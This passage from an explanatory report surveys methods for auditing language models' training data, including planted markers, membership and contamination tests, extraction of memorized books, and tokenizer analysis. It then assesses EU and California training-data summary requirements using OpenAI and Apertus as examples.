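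Software authors can mark their code without adding anything unusual to it. In *RepoMark* (Qu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), the author prepares several versions of each file that differ only in the name of a variable, publishes one at random and keeps the others private. The auditor ranks the versions of each file by the model's loss and adds up the ranks of the published ones. If the model was not trained on the published files, each rank is equally likely, so the auditor can calculate how often a low total would occur by chance. With the false-positive rate held to 5%, the method identified over 90% of the small repositories used in training, while the best earlier method identified about 54%.

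### Randomness that was already there

Most publishers planted no markers in their pages, and they can't add any to copies that developers already have. Some collections, though, happen to contain random strings. *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (Rossi, Marek and colleagues, 2026) uses hashes, shortened web addresses and cryptocurrency wallet addresses. An auditor who knows the format can generate an unlimited supply of similar strings that the model was not trained on.

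The auditor takes 100 real strings from the collection, generates 127 alternatives for each, and uses a classifier that combines several membership scores to rank each real string among its alternatives. If the developer did not train on the collection, the real strings should be spread evenly over the ranks. Rossi and colleagues tested this method on three Pythia models and one OLMo model. All 31 tests on collections used in training gave p-values below 0.01. None of the seven tests on unused collections did, although two gave p-values below 0.1. Seven tests is a small sample for judging how often the method gives false alarms.

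The generated strings must match the real ones exactly, including in details such as capitalisation. When the team got these details wrong, the test flagged collections that the developer had not used. A more basic problem is that some natural strings appear all over the web. Wei and colleagues mention the hash of an empty file, which turns up in error messages and code. A model could have learned such a string from anywhere, as with Harry Potter, so an auditor would want strings that occur only in the suspect collection. A site about home remedies may have few of these, while a parenting forum full of shortened links would probably have more.

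Benchmarks, the standard sets of questions that researchers use to compare models, can contain another kind of randomness. The file lists its questions in some order, and if that order is arbitrary, a model that never trained on the file should have no preference for it. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, turn this into a test. They cut the file into blocks of consecutive questions, and for each block compute

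log-probability of the block in its published order − average log-probability over many shuffled orders.

If the differences are above zero on average, by more than chance would explain, the developer probably trained on the file.

They checked the method on a 1.4-billion-parameter model after inserting ten benchmarks into its training corpus. The test detected all seven benchmarks they had inserted at least ten times, but none of the three they had inserted once. In a further experiment, detection became reliable at around four copies. They then tested four open models on eight benchmarks and found little sign of contamination. The clearest exception was a science benchmark on Mistral 7B, with a p-value of 0.001, which they treat as borderline because they had run so many tests.

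The guarantee fails if the published order was never random. MMLU, a widely used collection of exam questions, consists of many separate files, and the authors suspected that at least 14 of them were not in random order. The test also detects only copies of the file in its published order, so it would not catch a developer who shuffled the questions before training or who trained on the textbook the questions came from.

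### Comparing a collection with private texts

Many collections have neither planted marks nor useful random strings. *LLM Dataset Inference* offers a method for these if the owner also has private texts of the same kind, such as unpublished chapters. The auditor splits the suspect texts into two halves and does the same with the private texts. For every text in the first halves, the auditor computes 52 membership scores, then fits a linear model to find which scores best separate the suspect texts from the private ones, because a score that works on one kind of text often fails on another. The auditor then applies the fitted model to the second halves and uses a t-test, a standard comparison of two averages, to check whether the groups still differ.

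On the largest Pythia model, the method distinguished used from unused texts in all 20 parts of the Pile, with 1,000 texts from each group. For more than half of the parts, about 100 were enough. It raised no false alarms when both groups came from unused data, but its p-value threshold of 0.1 allows a false alarm in one of every ten such tests. Other researchers later tried the method on a smaller Pythia model, with five collections that made up less than 0.001% of the added training data. It detected two of them at the usual threshold of 0.05 and would have detected four at 0.1.

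The private texts are the weak point. The comparison was fair in the Pile experiments because both groups were randomly selected from the same source. A novelist's rejected drafts are not a random selection, so Zhang and colleagues' objections fully apply to them. A publisher could prepare for an audit by holding back a random tenth of its articles, but it would have to keep them private and ensure that the published ones didn't influence other pages in the corpus.

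### Showing that a collection was not used

A hospital that lent a developer patient records under a contract forbidding training would want evidence that the developer did not train on them. Failing to find traces of the records is not enough, because the tests above miss much real use. In *Detecting Non-Membership in LLM Training Data via Rank Correlations*, Shetty, Haque and colleagues (2026) propose a test called PRISM that looks for positive evidence of non-use.

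If two models have never trained on a set of documents, their rankings of the documents by how hard they are to predict tend to be similar. Training one of the models on the documents makes the rankings less similar. Shetty and colleagues rank the documents with Min-K%++, a refinement of Min-K% that adjusts each token's log-probability to account for the other tokens the model could have predicted at that point. They compare rankings by Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. On a set of Wikipedia articles, the correlation between two Pythia models was 0.84 when neither had trained on the articles, and 0.25 after one had.

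An auditor still has to decide how high a correlation is high enough. PRISM therefore uses three models:

1. The target is the model under audit.
2. The reference is an open model that could not have trained on the collection, usually because it is older.
3. The distilled reference is a copy of the reference that the auditor trains on the collection while also making it imitate the target's predictions. It stands in for a version of the target that did train on the data.

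The test statistic is

Δ = correlation(reference, target) − correlation(distilled reference, target).

If Δ is clearly above zero, the target resembles the untrained model more than the trained one, and the auditor concludes that the developer did not use the collection. To check that Δ is clearly above zero, the auditor recalculates it on 10,000 random resamples of the documents.

PRISM correctly found that four Pythia models had not trained on any of eight collections. The researchers then trained the smallest model further on parts of those collections and six billion other tokens. PRISM never wrongly concluded that the model had not trained on one of these parts. It correctly found that the model had not trained on seven of the eight held-back parts, and was inconclusive on the other.

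These results depended on a good reference model. With either of two smaller reference models, PRISM wrongly cleared the further-trained model of training on three of the four collections tested. The p-values for these errors were all 0.03 or lower, and one was 0.0004. This is a serious flaw for a compliance test, and it resembles the problem that Zhang and colleagues describe. The p-value reflects how much Δ varies with the choice of documents, not how often a model that did train on the data would produce a positive Δ, and the distilled reference is only a guess at that model.

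The reference that worked for the further-trained model had one billion parameters, while the target had 410 million. An auditor of a frontier model would have to use a reference much weaker than its target, especially since the reference must predate the collection and older models are usually less capable. PRISM also assumes that the developer used all of the collection or none of it, so it can't help if the developer trained on a third of the hospital's records.

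### If the developer changes the data first

All these methods assume that the text in the training corpus resembles the text the auditor tests. *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (Ertan, Böge and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption. It considers a dispute in which a prosecutor tests the model on the original text, the accused developer may have paraphrased that text before training, and the judge can't see the corpus.

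To simulate an accused developer, the researchers had other models rewrite documents from five sources. For each passage, they kept the version that best preserved the meaning while sharing the fewest words with the original. They then fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter model on the rewritten documents, going through them three times. When fine-tuning adjusted only a few of the weights, the average AUC of the strongest test, which used a reference model, fell from 0.88 to 0.71. The share of used documents it detected at a 1% false-positive rate fell from about 17% to 6%. The model had still learned the material; AI judges scored its answers to questions about the documents at 52.8, compared with 49.5 after training on the originals and 47.8 with no fine-tuning.

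When the team adjusted all the weights instead, the tests still reached AUCs of 0.7 to 0.8 on paraphrased data. Ertan and colleagues argue that the tests are nevertheless unfit as evidence, because paraphrasing shifts the scores so much that a judge has no stable threshold to apply. They tested single documents, and a test that pools results across many documents might still detect the collection if the auditor had a fair comparison. But three passes over a small dataset leave a much stronger trace than ordinary pretraining does, and paraphrasing could remove the weaker trace that pretraining leaves. Developers who train on synthetic data may also paraphrase their sources without meaning to hide anything.

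Deduplication is a more routine obstacle because it removes the repetition that planted strings and the order test rely on. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) suggests planting slightly different versions of a passage, which a filter for exact copies would miss.

Ordinary customers can't run most of these tests because they can't see the model's log-probabilities, but a few tests need only its text output. *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge* (2025) plants invented facts in the collection, and an auditor can then ask the finished chatbot about them. A health publisher probably would not want to publish invented facts. *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* (Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang, 2026) makes small edits so that randomly chosen pairs of words occur together more often, then counts those pairs in the model's output.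 This worked in fine-tuning even when marked text made up less than 5% of the tokens, though one publisher's share of a pretraining corpus would be far smaller. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) describes a text-only form of dataset inference that becomes unreliable if the developer used less than half of the collection.

In the table, "probably" and "could" mark entries that follow from how a test works, without a direct experiment.

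| Test | Needed in advance | After deduplication | After paraphrasing | With text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted random string | Mark before publication | Weaker if a filter removes repeated passages | Probably fails | No |
| Invented facts | Mark before publication | Probably works if the wording varies | Probably works if the facts remain | Yes |
| Word pairs | Mark before publication | Probably works | Probably fails | Yes |
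| Variable names in code | Mark before publication | Probably works | Probably fails if the developer renames variables | No |
| Natural identifiers | Nothing | Probably weaker | Probably works if the strings remain | No |
| Order test | A benchmark in random order | Fails if one copy remains | Probably fails | No |
| Dataset inference | Private texts of the same kind | Weaker | Probably weaker | Only in a separate version |
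| PRISM | An older, capable reference model | Probably little affected | Could wrongly clear the developer | No |

Qu and colleagues suggest that a court could order a developer to disclose log-probabilities for a test, which would remove the obstacle in the last column. Such an order would help most where the owner had marked the collection before the developer copied it. In Bartz v. Anthropic, the court ruled in 2025 that training on the authors' books did not infringe copyright. The ruling relied on documents and the company's admissions. According to Ertan and colleagues, the court considered no technical analysis of the model's behaviour.

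## What can be recovered from the model itself?

A model sometimes writes out a long passage from its corpus word for word, which is much more direct evidence than a small shift in probability. A model has memorized a passage if its weights encode it in some form, and extraction means getting the model to write the passage out. Only memorized text can be extracted, but there may be some that nobody manages to extract. An auditor can also learn something from the weights themselves and from the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens.

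### Why models memorize some passages

Training makes a passage a little more probable each time it appears, so models mostly memorize passages that the corpus repeats. The survey *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) reports that models trained on the original data produced ten times as much memorized text as models trained on deduplicated data. According to *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026), text that a model seems to have memorized after a single exposure often follows a template, so the model can reconstruct it from the pattern.

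Larger models memorize text after fewer repetitions. In *Democratizing AI* (2025), researchers trained existing models further on a small set of documents. After six passes, models with one to 13 billion parameters had memorized fewer than 1% of the documents, while two of Meta's open-weight Llama models, each with 70 billion parameters, had memorized 47% and 67%. These rates may not apply to pretraining, because six passes in quick succession probably cause more memorization than six copies scattered over trillions of tokens. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites estimates that models memorize between 0.1% and 10% of the sequences they train on.

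### How researchers measure extraction

The standard test takes 100 tokens from a text, gives the model the first 50 and checks whether it continues with exactly the next 50, which is about 37 words. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, calculate how likely this is:

*p* = *p*(*x*₅₁ | *x*₁, …, *x*₅₀) × … × *p*(*x*₁₀₀ | *x*₁, …, *x*₉₉).

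Even if the model gives every token a probability of 90%, *p* is only about 0.5%. The team counts a continuation as extracted if *p* is at least 0.1%, which requires an average of about 87% per token. A model rarely reaches that average on unfamiliar prose, because most sentences could continue in many ways.

They repeated the calculation along each book, moving forward ten characters at a time. A book's coverage is the share of its characters that fall inside at least one extracted continuation. They tested 14 models with published weights on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that Meta used to train Llama.

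In a random sample of passages from Books3, Llama 3.1 70B had memorized only about 0.6%. The average hides very large differences between books:

| Book | Coverage, Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 96.3% |
| *The Alchemist* | 49.1% |
| *Beloved* | about 12.5% |
| *Sandman Slim* | under 0.4% |

Most of the 200 books had coverage below 2%. Coverage differed between models of similar size. Coverage of *The Alchemist* was 3.9% for DeepSeek V1 67B and 5.8% for Qwen 2.5 72B. Coverage also depends on how much text the researcher supplies. With 800 tokens of context instead of 50, coverage of *Beloved* rose to nearly 80%.

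Each test starts from 50 tokens of the real text, so high coverage does not by itself mean that a model can produce a whole book in one go. But in what the team describes as an extreme case, Llama 3.1 70B generated a nearly exact copy of all 304 pages of *Harry Potter* from only the first few words.

To check for false alarms, they ran the same test on books published in 2025, after Llama was trained. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no passage came close to the threshold. They also tested Phi 4, which its developer did not train on whole copyrighted books. The only passages it reproduced from one book in Books3 were famous quotations, including lines from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama. As with planted strings, extraction therefore shows that the corpus contained some copy of a passage, but not which copy.

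### Books from commercial models

Carlini and colleagues published the first major study of extracting training data from large language models in 2021. In 2023, researchers extracted passages from ChatGPT, the longest a little over 4,000 characters. Commercial chatbots are harder to test than models with published weights, because developers train them to refuse some requests and may filter their output.

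Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, recovered text from books using four commercial models in August and September 2025. They counted only passages of at least 100 words that matched the book almost exactly and in the right order. By this measure they recovered 95.8% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. From Claude they also recovered more than 94% of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*.

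Most of their attempts on other books recovered 10% or less. A small percentage can still be strong evidence that a book was in the training data, since the 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* recovered from Grok 3 came to about 3,700 words. The percentages can't be used to rank the models, because the team used different settings for each one. GPT-4.1 scored low partly because it refused to continue past the first chapter, so its score is weak evidence of how much of the book its weights encode. Developers have since replaced all four models, and the results may not hold for their successors.

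### How long must a match be?

Short matches are weak evidence that a model trained on a text, because a good model can often guess the next few words of a text it never saw. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, measured this with OLMo 2 32B, whose corpus is public. They tested 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the corpus and 5,000 from entries dated after the training cutoff. When asked for ten tokens, the model reproduced 7.5% of the training passages and about 1.8% of the later ones, so ordinary prediction could account for roughly a quarter of the apparent extractions. When asked for 50 tokens, it reproduced 0.74% of the training passages and only one later passage, which turned out to contain text from the corpus. The two groups come from different years, as in WikiMIA, but it is hard to see how a difference in dates could make 50 tokens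 in a row predictable.

A dispute over commercial models centres on the length of a match. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) reports that after fine-tuning, such models reproduced up to 85–90% of some copyrighted books. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) rejects that figure because the underlying measure counts any five-word match anywhere in the book, pooled over about 100 times as much generated text as the book contains. The prompts also included details from the passages, which a model could have reassembled into matching phrases. For 24 of the 243 pairs of book and model, the measure gave 20–51% coverage even though no output matched more than 20 consecutive words of its excerpt.

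Running the same procedure on books published after the models' training would have shown how much of the coverage is spurious, but Liu and colleagues did not do this. Cooper accepts their longest matches, of up to about 460 words, as real extraction. The models had therefore memorized parts of some books, but the headline percentage is not a reliable measure of how much. (Cooper also co-wrote the two book studies above, which use stricter measures.)

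### What a failed extraction means

A model may have memorized far more than it will ever write out. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 70B on *The Da Vinci Code* and on a later book by the same author that it could not have trained on. They counted a passage of *The Da Vinci Code* as memorized if the model gave it a higher probability than any passage of the later book, excluding that book's quotations from older sources. By this measure, the model had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% of it was likely to appear word for word within 100,000 attempts. A passage that only just met this threshold would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts.

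An auditor with log-probabilities could therefore find evidence of memorization that someone with only a chat window would never get. But the threshold comes from a single comparison book, so its false-positive rate is unknown.

Even log-probabilities may show no trace of a text the developer used. *Killer Instinct* was in Books3, yet Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues found effectively no sign that Llama had memorized it. Failing to extract a text is therefore weak evidence that it was absent from the training data, especially for something like the honey page, which may have appeared there only once.

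Exact matching can also miss post-training data. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) uses an embedding model to compare outputs with training examples by meaning. By a conservative estimate, string matching would have found a tenth as much of the training data. Comparing by meaning helps an auditor recover the kind of material a developer used, but a long verbatim match is stronger evidence that the developer used a particular example.

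Whether a model can reproduce a text doesn't show how that text affected its behaviour in general. A model might be able to reproduce a web page that recommends honey for babies but still warn a parent against it, because the model also learned from medical guidance. It could also have picked up the bad advice without being able to reproduce the page.

### Restoring surprising words

An auditor can avoid asking for long passages by testing single words. Ravichander, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Guided Identification of Training Data Imprint in (Proprietary) Large Language Models*, propose a test that needs only the model's text output:

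1. A small language model scores the words in a passage, and the auditor selects those that are hardest to predict from the context.
2. The auditor can discard words that other small models guess correctly, since general knowledge may be enough to supply them.
3. The auditor hides the remaining words one at a time and asks the tested model to fill each gap.
4. If the model restores at least two, the auditor counts the passage as memorized.

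If the honey page named the village where the writer's grandmother kept bees, for example, the auditor would hide the village's name.

This test used about 8,000 excerpts, half from well-known books and half from books published after the models' cutoffs. With characters' names hidden, GPT-4 restored enough of them to flag 75% of the excerpts from well-known books, and 82% of all the excerpts flagged were from those books. This implies that the test wrongly flagged about 16% of the excerpts from newer books, a rate far too high to support an accusation about one text. The test flagged 47% of the excerpts from well-known books with GPT-3.5 and 30% with Llama 2 70B.

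It did worse on news. The team compared 100 *New York Times* articles the newspaper submitted as evidence in its lawsuit against OpenAI with 100 later articles from CNN. The most precise version for GPT-4 was correct for 70% of the articles it flagged, but it flagged only 14% of the *Times* articles.

The book excerpts come from a benchmark that Das and colleagues beat by counting words. A model can also learn the name of a character in a famous novel from reviews and summaries, so restoring the name may show only that the model has information about the book. In a more controlled test, GPT-3.5 was fine-tuned on exam questions released after its training cutoff, and the share of hidden words it restored rose from 17% to 90%. This shows that the probe responds to training, although fine-tuning is a much easier case than pretraining.

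### What a tokenizer reveals

Developers often publish the tokenizers of closed models so that customers can estimate what a request will cost. Most build them with byte-pair encoding, which starts with single bytes (roughly, characters), finds the most common adjacent pair in a sample of text, merges it into one token and repeats. The result is an ordered list of merges. In GPT-4o's tokenizer, the 52nd merge joins a semicolon to a line break. This must have been the most common pair left at that point, which suggests that the sample contained a lot of computer code.

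Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixture Inference*, use the whole list to estimate the mix. They collect sample text for each category, such as French, code or books, and replay the merges on it. Let *cᵢ*(*q*) be how often a pair *q* occurs in the sample for category *i* at a given step, and *αᵢ* that category's unknown share of the tokenizer's data. If the tokenizer merged pair *m* at that step, then for every other pair *q*

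Σ *αᵢcᵢ*(*m*) ≥ Σ *αᵢcᵢ*(*q*).

Thousands of merges give a huge number of these inequalities. Sample text never matches the real data exactly, so a standard optimization method finds the shares that violate the inequalities least.

In tests on tokenizers trained on known mixtures of five categories of text, the typical error was about 0.02 percentage points for languages and 1.3 for types of English text, which share most of their vocabulary. The error for languages rose to about 1.7 points when the estimates used Wikipedia pages as samples of each language, although the tokenizer had learned from general web text.

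An estimated 39% of the data used to train GPT-4o's tokenizer was not in English, compared with 3% for GPT-3.5's. Code made up an estimated 63% or so of the data for GPT-3.5's tokenizer and about 57% for the one Anthropic used for its early Claude models.

These are estimates of the tokenizer's training data, which can differ from the model's. Meta reported that books made up 4.5% of the training data for the first Llama model, but Hayase and colleagues estimate 23% for its tokenizer. Developers also reuse tokenizers. Llama 3's tokenizer begins with 100,000 merges copied from GPT-3.5's, so those merges reflect OpenAI's choices. A tokenizer can suggest which languages and broad kinds of text a developer had in mind, but it cannot show how much of the final corpus was paediatric guidance, or anything about post-training.

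Later work seeks finer detail. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) applies membership tests to the tokenizer instead of the model. *Can Released LLM Vocabularies Support Token-Level Estimation of Hidden Corpora?* (2026) examines whether a published vocabulary can support estimates for individual tokens, whereas Hayase and colleagues' method gives only broad proportions.

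### What the weights reveal

If a developer publishes a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning, the difference between them contains information about the fine-tuning data. In *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) search a large collection of public web text for the documents that best account for that difference. They then train a model on those documents to see how close it comes to the developer's fine-tuned model.

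A model trained on documents the method selected from a public collection reached 80% accuracy at sorting news articles by topic, compared with 65% for randomly chosen documents and 88% for the expert benchmark. The method works even if the collection contains none of the real training data. An auditor can therefore learn from the selected documents what kind of text would have had a similar effect, but can't treat them as evidence of which documents the developer used.

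## What do the published summaries of training data reveal?

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires developers who release a general-purpose AI model in the European Union to publish a summary of its training data. The requirement has applied to new models since 2 August 2025. In the Act, "general-purpose" means able to do many different kinds of task, so the term covers all frontier models. An auditor can learn facts from a summary that are very hard to infer from a model's behaviour, such as whether the developer trained on its customers' conversations, but has to trust that the developer reported them accurately.

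According to the law's preamble, the summary should help copyright holders and others enforce their rights. It should be comprehensive in scope but not technically detailed, so that developers can keep their trade secrets.

### The European form

In July 2025 the European Commission published the form that developers have to fill in. They must include data from every stage of training.

| Part of the form | What the developer must disclose |
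|---|---|
| Size | One of three bands for each type of data. For text, the bands are under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion |
| Content | A general description of the text, images, audio and video, the languages, and the date of the newest data |
| Public datasets | The name of each large dataset, with a link, and a general description of the others |
| Licensed data | Whether the developer has licences from rightsholders, and for which types of data |
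| Other private data | Names if they are already public, otherwise a general description |
| Crawled data | The crawlers' names, purpose and behaviour, the dates, the kinds of site, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content |
| User data | Whether the developer trained on conversations with the model or on data from its other products, and which products |
| Synthetic data | The models that generated it, by name if they are on the market |
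| Other sources | A description of anything else, such as scanned documents or people's feedback on answers |
| Processing | How the developer respected opt-outs and removed illegal content |

The size bands are so wide that the largest figure in the middle band for text is 10,000 times the smallest. A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3% of the material of its type, such as text, that the developer took from public datasets.

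Developers have to disclose the least about licensed data, and they don't have to name any publishers. The Commission reasons that the rightsholders already have this information because they signed the contracts. That is reasonable for the publishers, but it doesn't help an auditor who wants to know what the model was trained on.

The list of domains (site names such as example.com) is also incomplete. It covers only pages that the developer crawled itself or paid someone to crawl. Pages from Common Crawl belong under public datasets, so the honey page could be in the corpus even if its site is not on the list. The list also has to include only the top 10% of domains, which could leave out a small site about home remedies. Smaller companies can list just the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. For unlisted domains, the Commission recommends that developers tell rightsholders on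 request whether they used content from them. This would come close to telling the auditor whether the page is in the corpus, but developers don't have to do it.

Developers have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for models they released before the obligation began. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, started enforcing the obligation on 2 August 2026. It can check whether a developer has filled in the form properly and demand corrections. The maximum fine is 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

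### California's version

California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, requires similar disclosures from developers of generative AI. The law has 12 categories of disclosure and also applies to companies that substantially modify or fine-tune a model, according to an overview by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *Exploring California’s Generative AI Training Data Transparency Act* (2026).

A developer must describe where its datasets came from or who owns them, how they serve the system's purpose, and what types of data points they contain and roughly how many. It must state whether the datasets include copyrighted material, personal information or aggregate consumer information, and whether it bought or licensed them. It must also explain how it cleaned the data, when it collected and first used them, and whether it used synthetic data.

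California's AB 2013 covers copyright and personal information more directly than the EU's rules do. But it requires only a high-level summary, sets no standard form, and doesn't make developers list the websites they crawled. It might be enforced through California's Unfair Competition Law, a general law against unlawful business practices. xAI, the developer of Grok, has sued to block AB 2013.

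### How researchers grade the summaries

The best evidence on how developers have filled in the European form comes from the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, working with the Mozilla Foundation, a non-profit organisation. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, describe the method. (GPAI stands for general-purpose AI.)

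They split the form into 242 questions, such as whether the developer gives contact details. One assessor marks each answer as sufficient (1), partly sufficient (0.5) or insufficient (0), and a second assessor checks the marks. Each question has a weight from 1 to 25, depending on how important the team considers it. The AI Accountability Lab's *Methodology* gives the calculation, which uses only the questions that apply to the model:

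score = 100 × (sum of mark × weight) / (sum of weights).

Each summary receives two scores, one for transparency and one for usefulness. The transparency score combines clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness. The usefulness score combines accessibility, including how easy the document is to find, and comprehension, meaning whether the intended readers can understand it. The minimum score is 95 for an A+, 60 for a C+, 50 for a C and 40 for a D+.

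The AI Accountability Lab's grades are an imperfect guide to what an auditor can learn. The lab assumes that an answer is correct unless something else in the summary contradicts it, which raises the transparency score. It is also stricter than the law, because it marks developers down for leaving optional fields empty. Its *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives Anthropic's summary for that model 100% for consistency and 84% for correctness, but only 40% for completeness, with an overall transparency score of 56%.

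A developer can also get a high grade because it has little to report. Bria AI, which develops image generators, reported that it trained one model only on licensed data, and the form requires almost no detail about licensed data. Its summary scored 95% for usefulness, although readers learn very little from it about which images the company used.

The developers of Apertus 1.5, a family of open models from Switzerland, linked to their main datasets in their summary. In the section on crawlers, they ticked the box to say they had used them and left the rest blank. The AI Accountability Lab's *Apertus v1.5* (2026) gave the summary 54% for transparency in August, slightly below the score for Anthropic's summary. By December the grade had risen to a B+. Even in August, an auditor could have learned far more about Apertus's data than about Claude's, so the grades mainly measure how well a developer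 filled in the form.

### What they found

In January 2026, five months after the obligation began, Blankvoort and colleagues could find only five documents to assess. One was a Microsoft file that was structured like the required summary, though Microsoft did not present it as one. They found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. Some of these companies had briefly described their data in other documents, but those descriptions were far less detailed than the form requires, according to Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*.

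Many more summaries appeared around the start of enforcement. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) gives the counts for 7 August. By early December, the lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries, 64 of them graded, and 46 models whose summaries the team believed were missing.

| Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
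|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron and Monad (Pleias) | A+ | A+ |
| Apertus, first version | A | A+ |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | C+ | D+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | C+ | C |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic) | C | D+ |

None of the graded summaries from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta or xAI had a usefulness grade above C.

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) argue in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* that if small teams can complete the form, well-funded companies can too. The comparison with Pleias, a French company that develops small open models, is not entirely fair, because Pleias trained Baguettotron and Monad on fewer than 200 billion tokens from a single synthetic dataset, according to its *SYNTH*. That is less than a fiftieth of the text that OpenAI reports for GPT-6 Astra. Apertus is a better comparison, because version 1.5 was trained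 on 17 trillion tokens and is in the same size band as the frontier models. The amount of data alone therefore can't explain the vague answers. But the Apertus team used no licensed or user data and had decided from the start to publish its datasets, so it had fewer secrets to protect.

The count of 46 missing summaries is less certain than the grades. It includes 14 for Google models, one of which is Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. But Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) covers the whole "Gemini 3 Pro family" and names Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as a member. The Commission lets developers use one summary for several models if the content would be identical for each. The lab doubts that this is true of Google's models, but outsiders cannot easily check because it depends on the training data. There may also be summaries that nobody has found, since there is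 no central register. The lab found OpenAI's through a general help page about the AI Act instead of OpenAI's model documentation.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a voluntary measure, rewards a company for disclosing facts in any public document, while the law requires one particular document for each model. IBM could therefore do very well on the index even though four of its models are on the lab's list of missing summaries. On OpenAI, the two assessments largely agree. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, part of the index, reproduces the company's description of the data for two earlier models, o3 and o4-mini. The assessors noted that OpenAI had described some of its methods for acquiring data but had not stated clearly which ones it used.

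### What the frontier summaries add

The frontier developers' summaries contain some concrete facts. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, reports that part of the corpus comes from "acquired physical texts" and that the company may train on data from its employees' use of unreleased models. An author whose book exists only in print can now learn that Anthropic trains on printed texts, but not whether it used that book. Google confirms that it trains on users' chats with its Gemini apps. OpenAI reports that it generates some synthetic data with other companies' models, though it doesn't name them.

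Some answers do not give the information the form requires. The form has yes and no boxes for whether the developer has licensing agreements with rightsholders. OpenAI added a third box, "Other", and explained that its partnerships may include access to private archives. Google names no datasets in the field for large public datasets and instead describes them as coming from sectors such as education and law. It gives the model's knowledge cutoff in the field for crawling dates.

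### Two summaries and the honey page

The effect of these gaps is clearest when an auditor tries to use a summary. The honey case raises four questions, about presence, composition, filtering and cause. An auditor can compare OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra with the Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers Apertus 1.5.

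To find out whether the honey page was in the corpus of GPT-6 Astra, the auditor would start with Common Crawl, the only dataset OpenAI names. Common Crawl regularly publishes new snapshots of the web, each with an index of its pages, but OpenAI doesn't state which snapshots it used. If it did, the auditor could search their indexes for the page. If the page was in none of them, the auditor could rule out Common Crawl as the source. If it was in one, OpenAI had obtained a copy, although its filters might have removed the page before training. The AI Accountability Lab found that most developers that named Common Crawl left out the version.

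The page might also have come from OpenAI's own crawler. The Commission wants a list of domains, but OpenAI describes kinds of site, such as research repositories, government resources and "community and general-interest sites". The last group could include a home-remedies site and millions of others. Anthropic's answer for Claude Opus 5 is no more specific, since it mentions domains ending in .com, .org and .net. The lab gives the example of Reddit, which sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments. Anthropic's summaries don't show whether the company crawled Reddit.

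OpenAI does name its crawler, GPTBot, so the owner of the home-remedies site could search the server's logs for its visits and block it in future. (According to the lab, some developers, including Mistral, had not disclosed even their crawlers' names in August.) But the logs would not settle whether the site is in the training data, because someone else must have collected the earliest pages. OpenAI says the data was collected from March 2013 to May 2026, a period that begins more than two years before the company existed.

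For Apertus, the auditor can search the data. The institute links to its large datasets, including FineWeb-2, a filtered collection of web text in more than 1,000 languages, and publishes the full list of pretraining datasets online. If the honey page is in none of them, it was probably not in the pretraining data. If it is in one, the auditor still has to check whether the institute's own filters removed it. The institute also reported using crawlers and synthetic data but gave no details, so some text may have come from outside the listed datasets.

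Neither summary gives the composition of the corpus. OpenAI's doesn't let an auditor estimate how much of the text concerns infant health. An auditor can download the institute's datasets and count the text on that subject, but would also need to know how heavily the institute weighted each dataset in training. The form doesn't require developers to report those weights.

The OpenAI and Swiss institute summaries differ most on filtering. OpenAI lists measures that its screening for illegal content "may include", without saying whether it used any of them on this model's data. The lab found similar wording in Microsoft's summaries and warned that it leaves readers unsure whether a company took the step. The Swiss institute reports removing pages from websites that had blocked at least one common AI crawler by January 2025, including copies of those pages from as early as 2013. It also reports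 removing toxic documents with a classifier that it names. It has published the filtering code for the first version of Apertus and promised the rest for version 1.5.

An auditor with the code and the original datasets could run the filter on the honey page. The toxicity classifier would probably let the page through, because it gives its dangerous advice in a friendly tone. Auditors can't run this kind of test for GPT-6 Astra.

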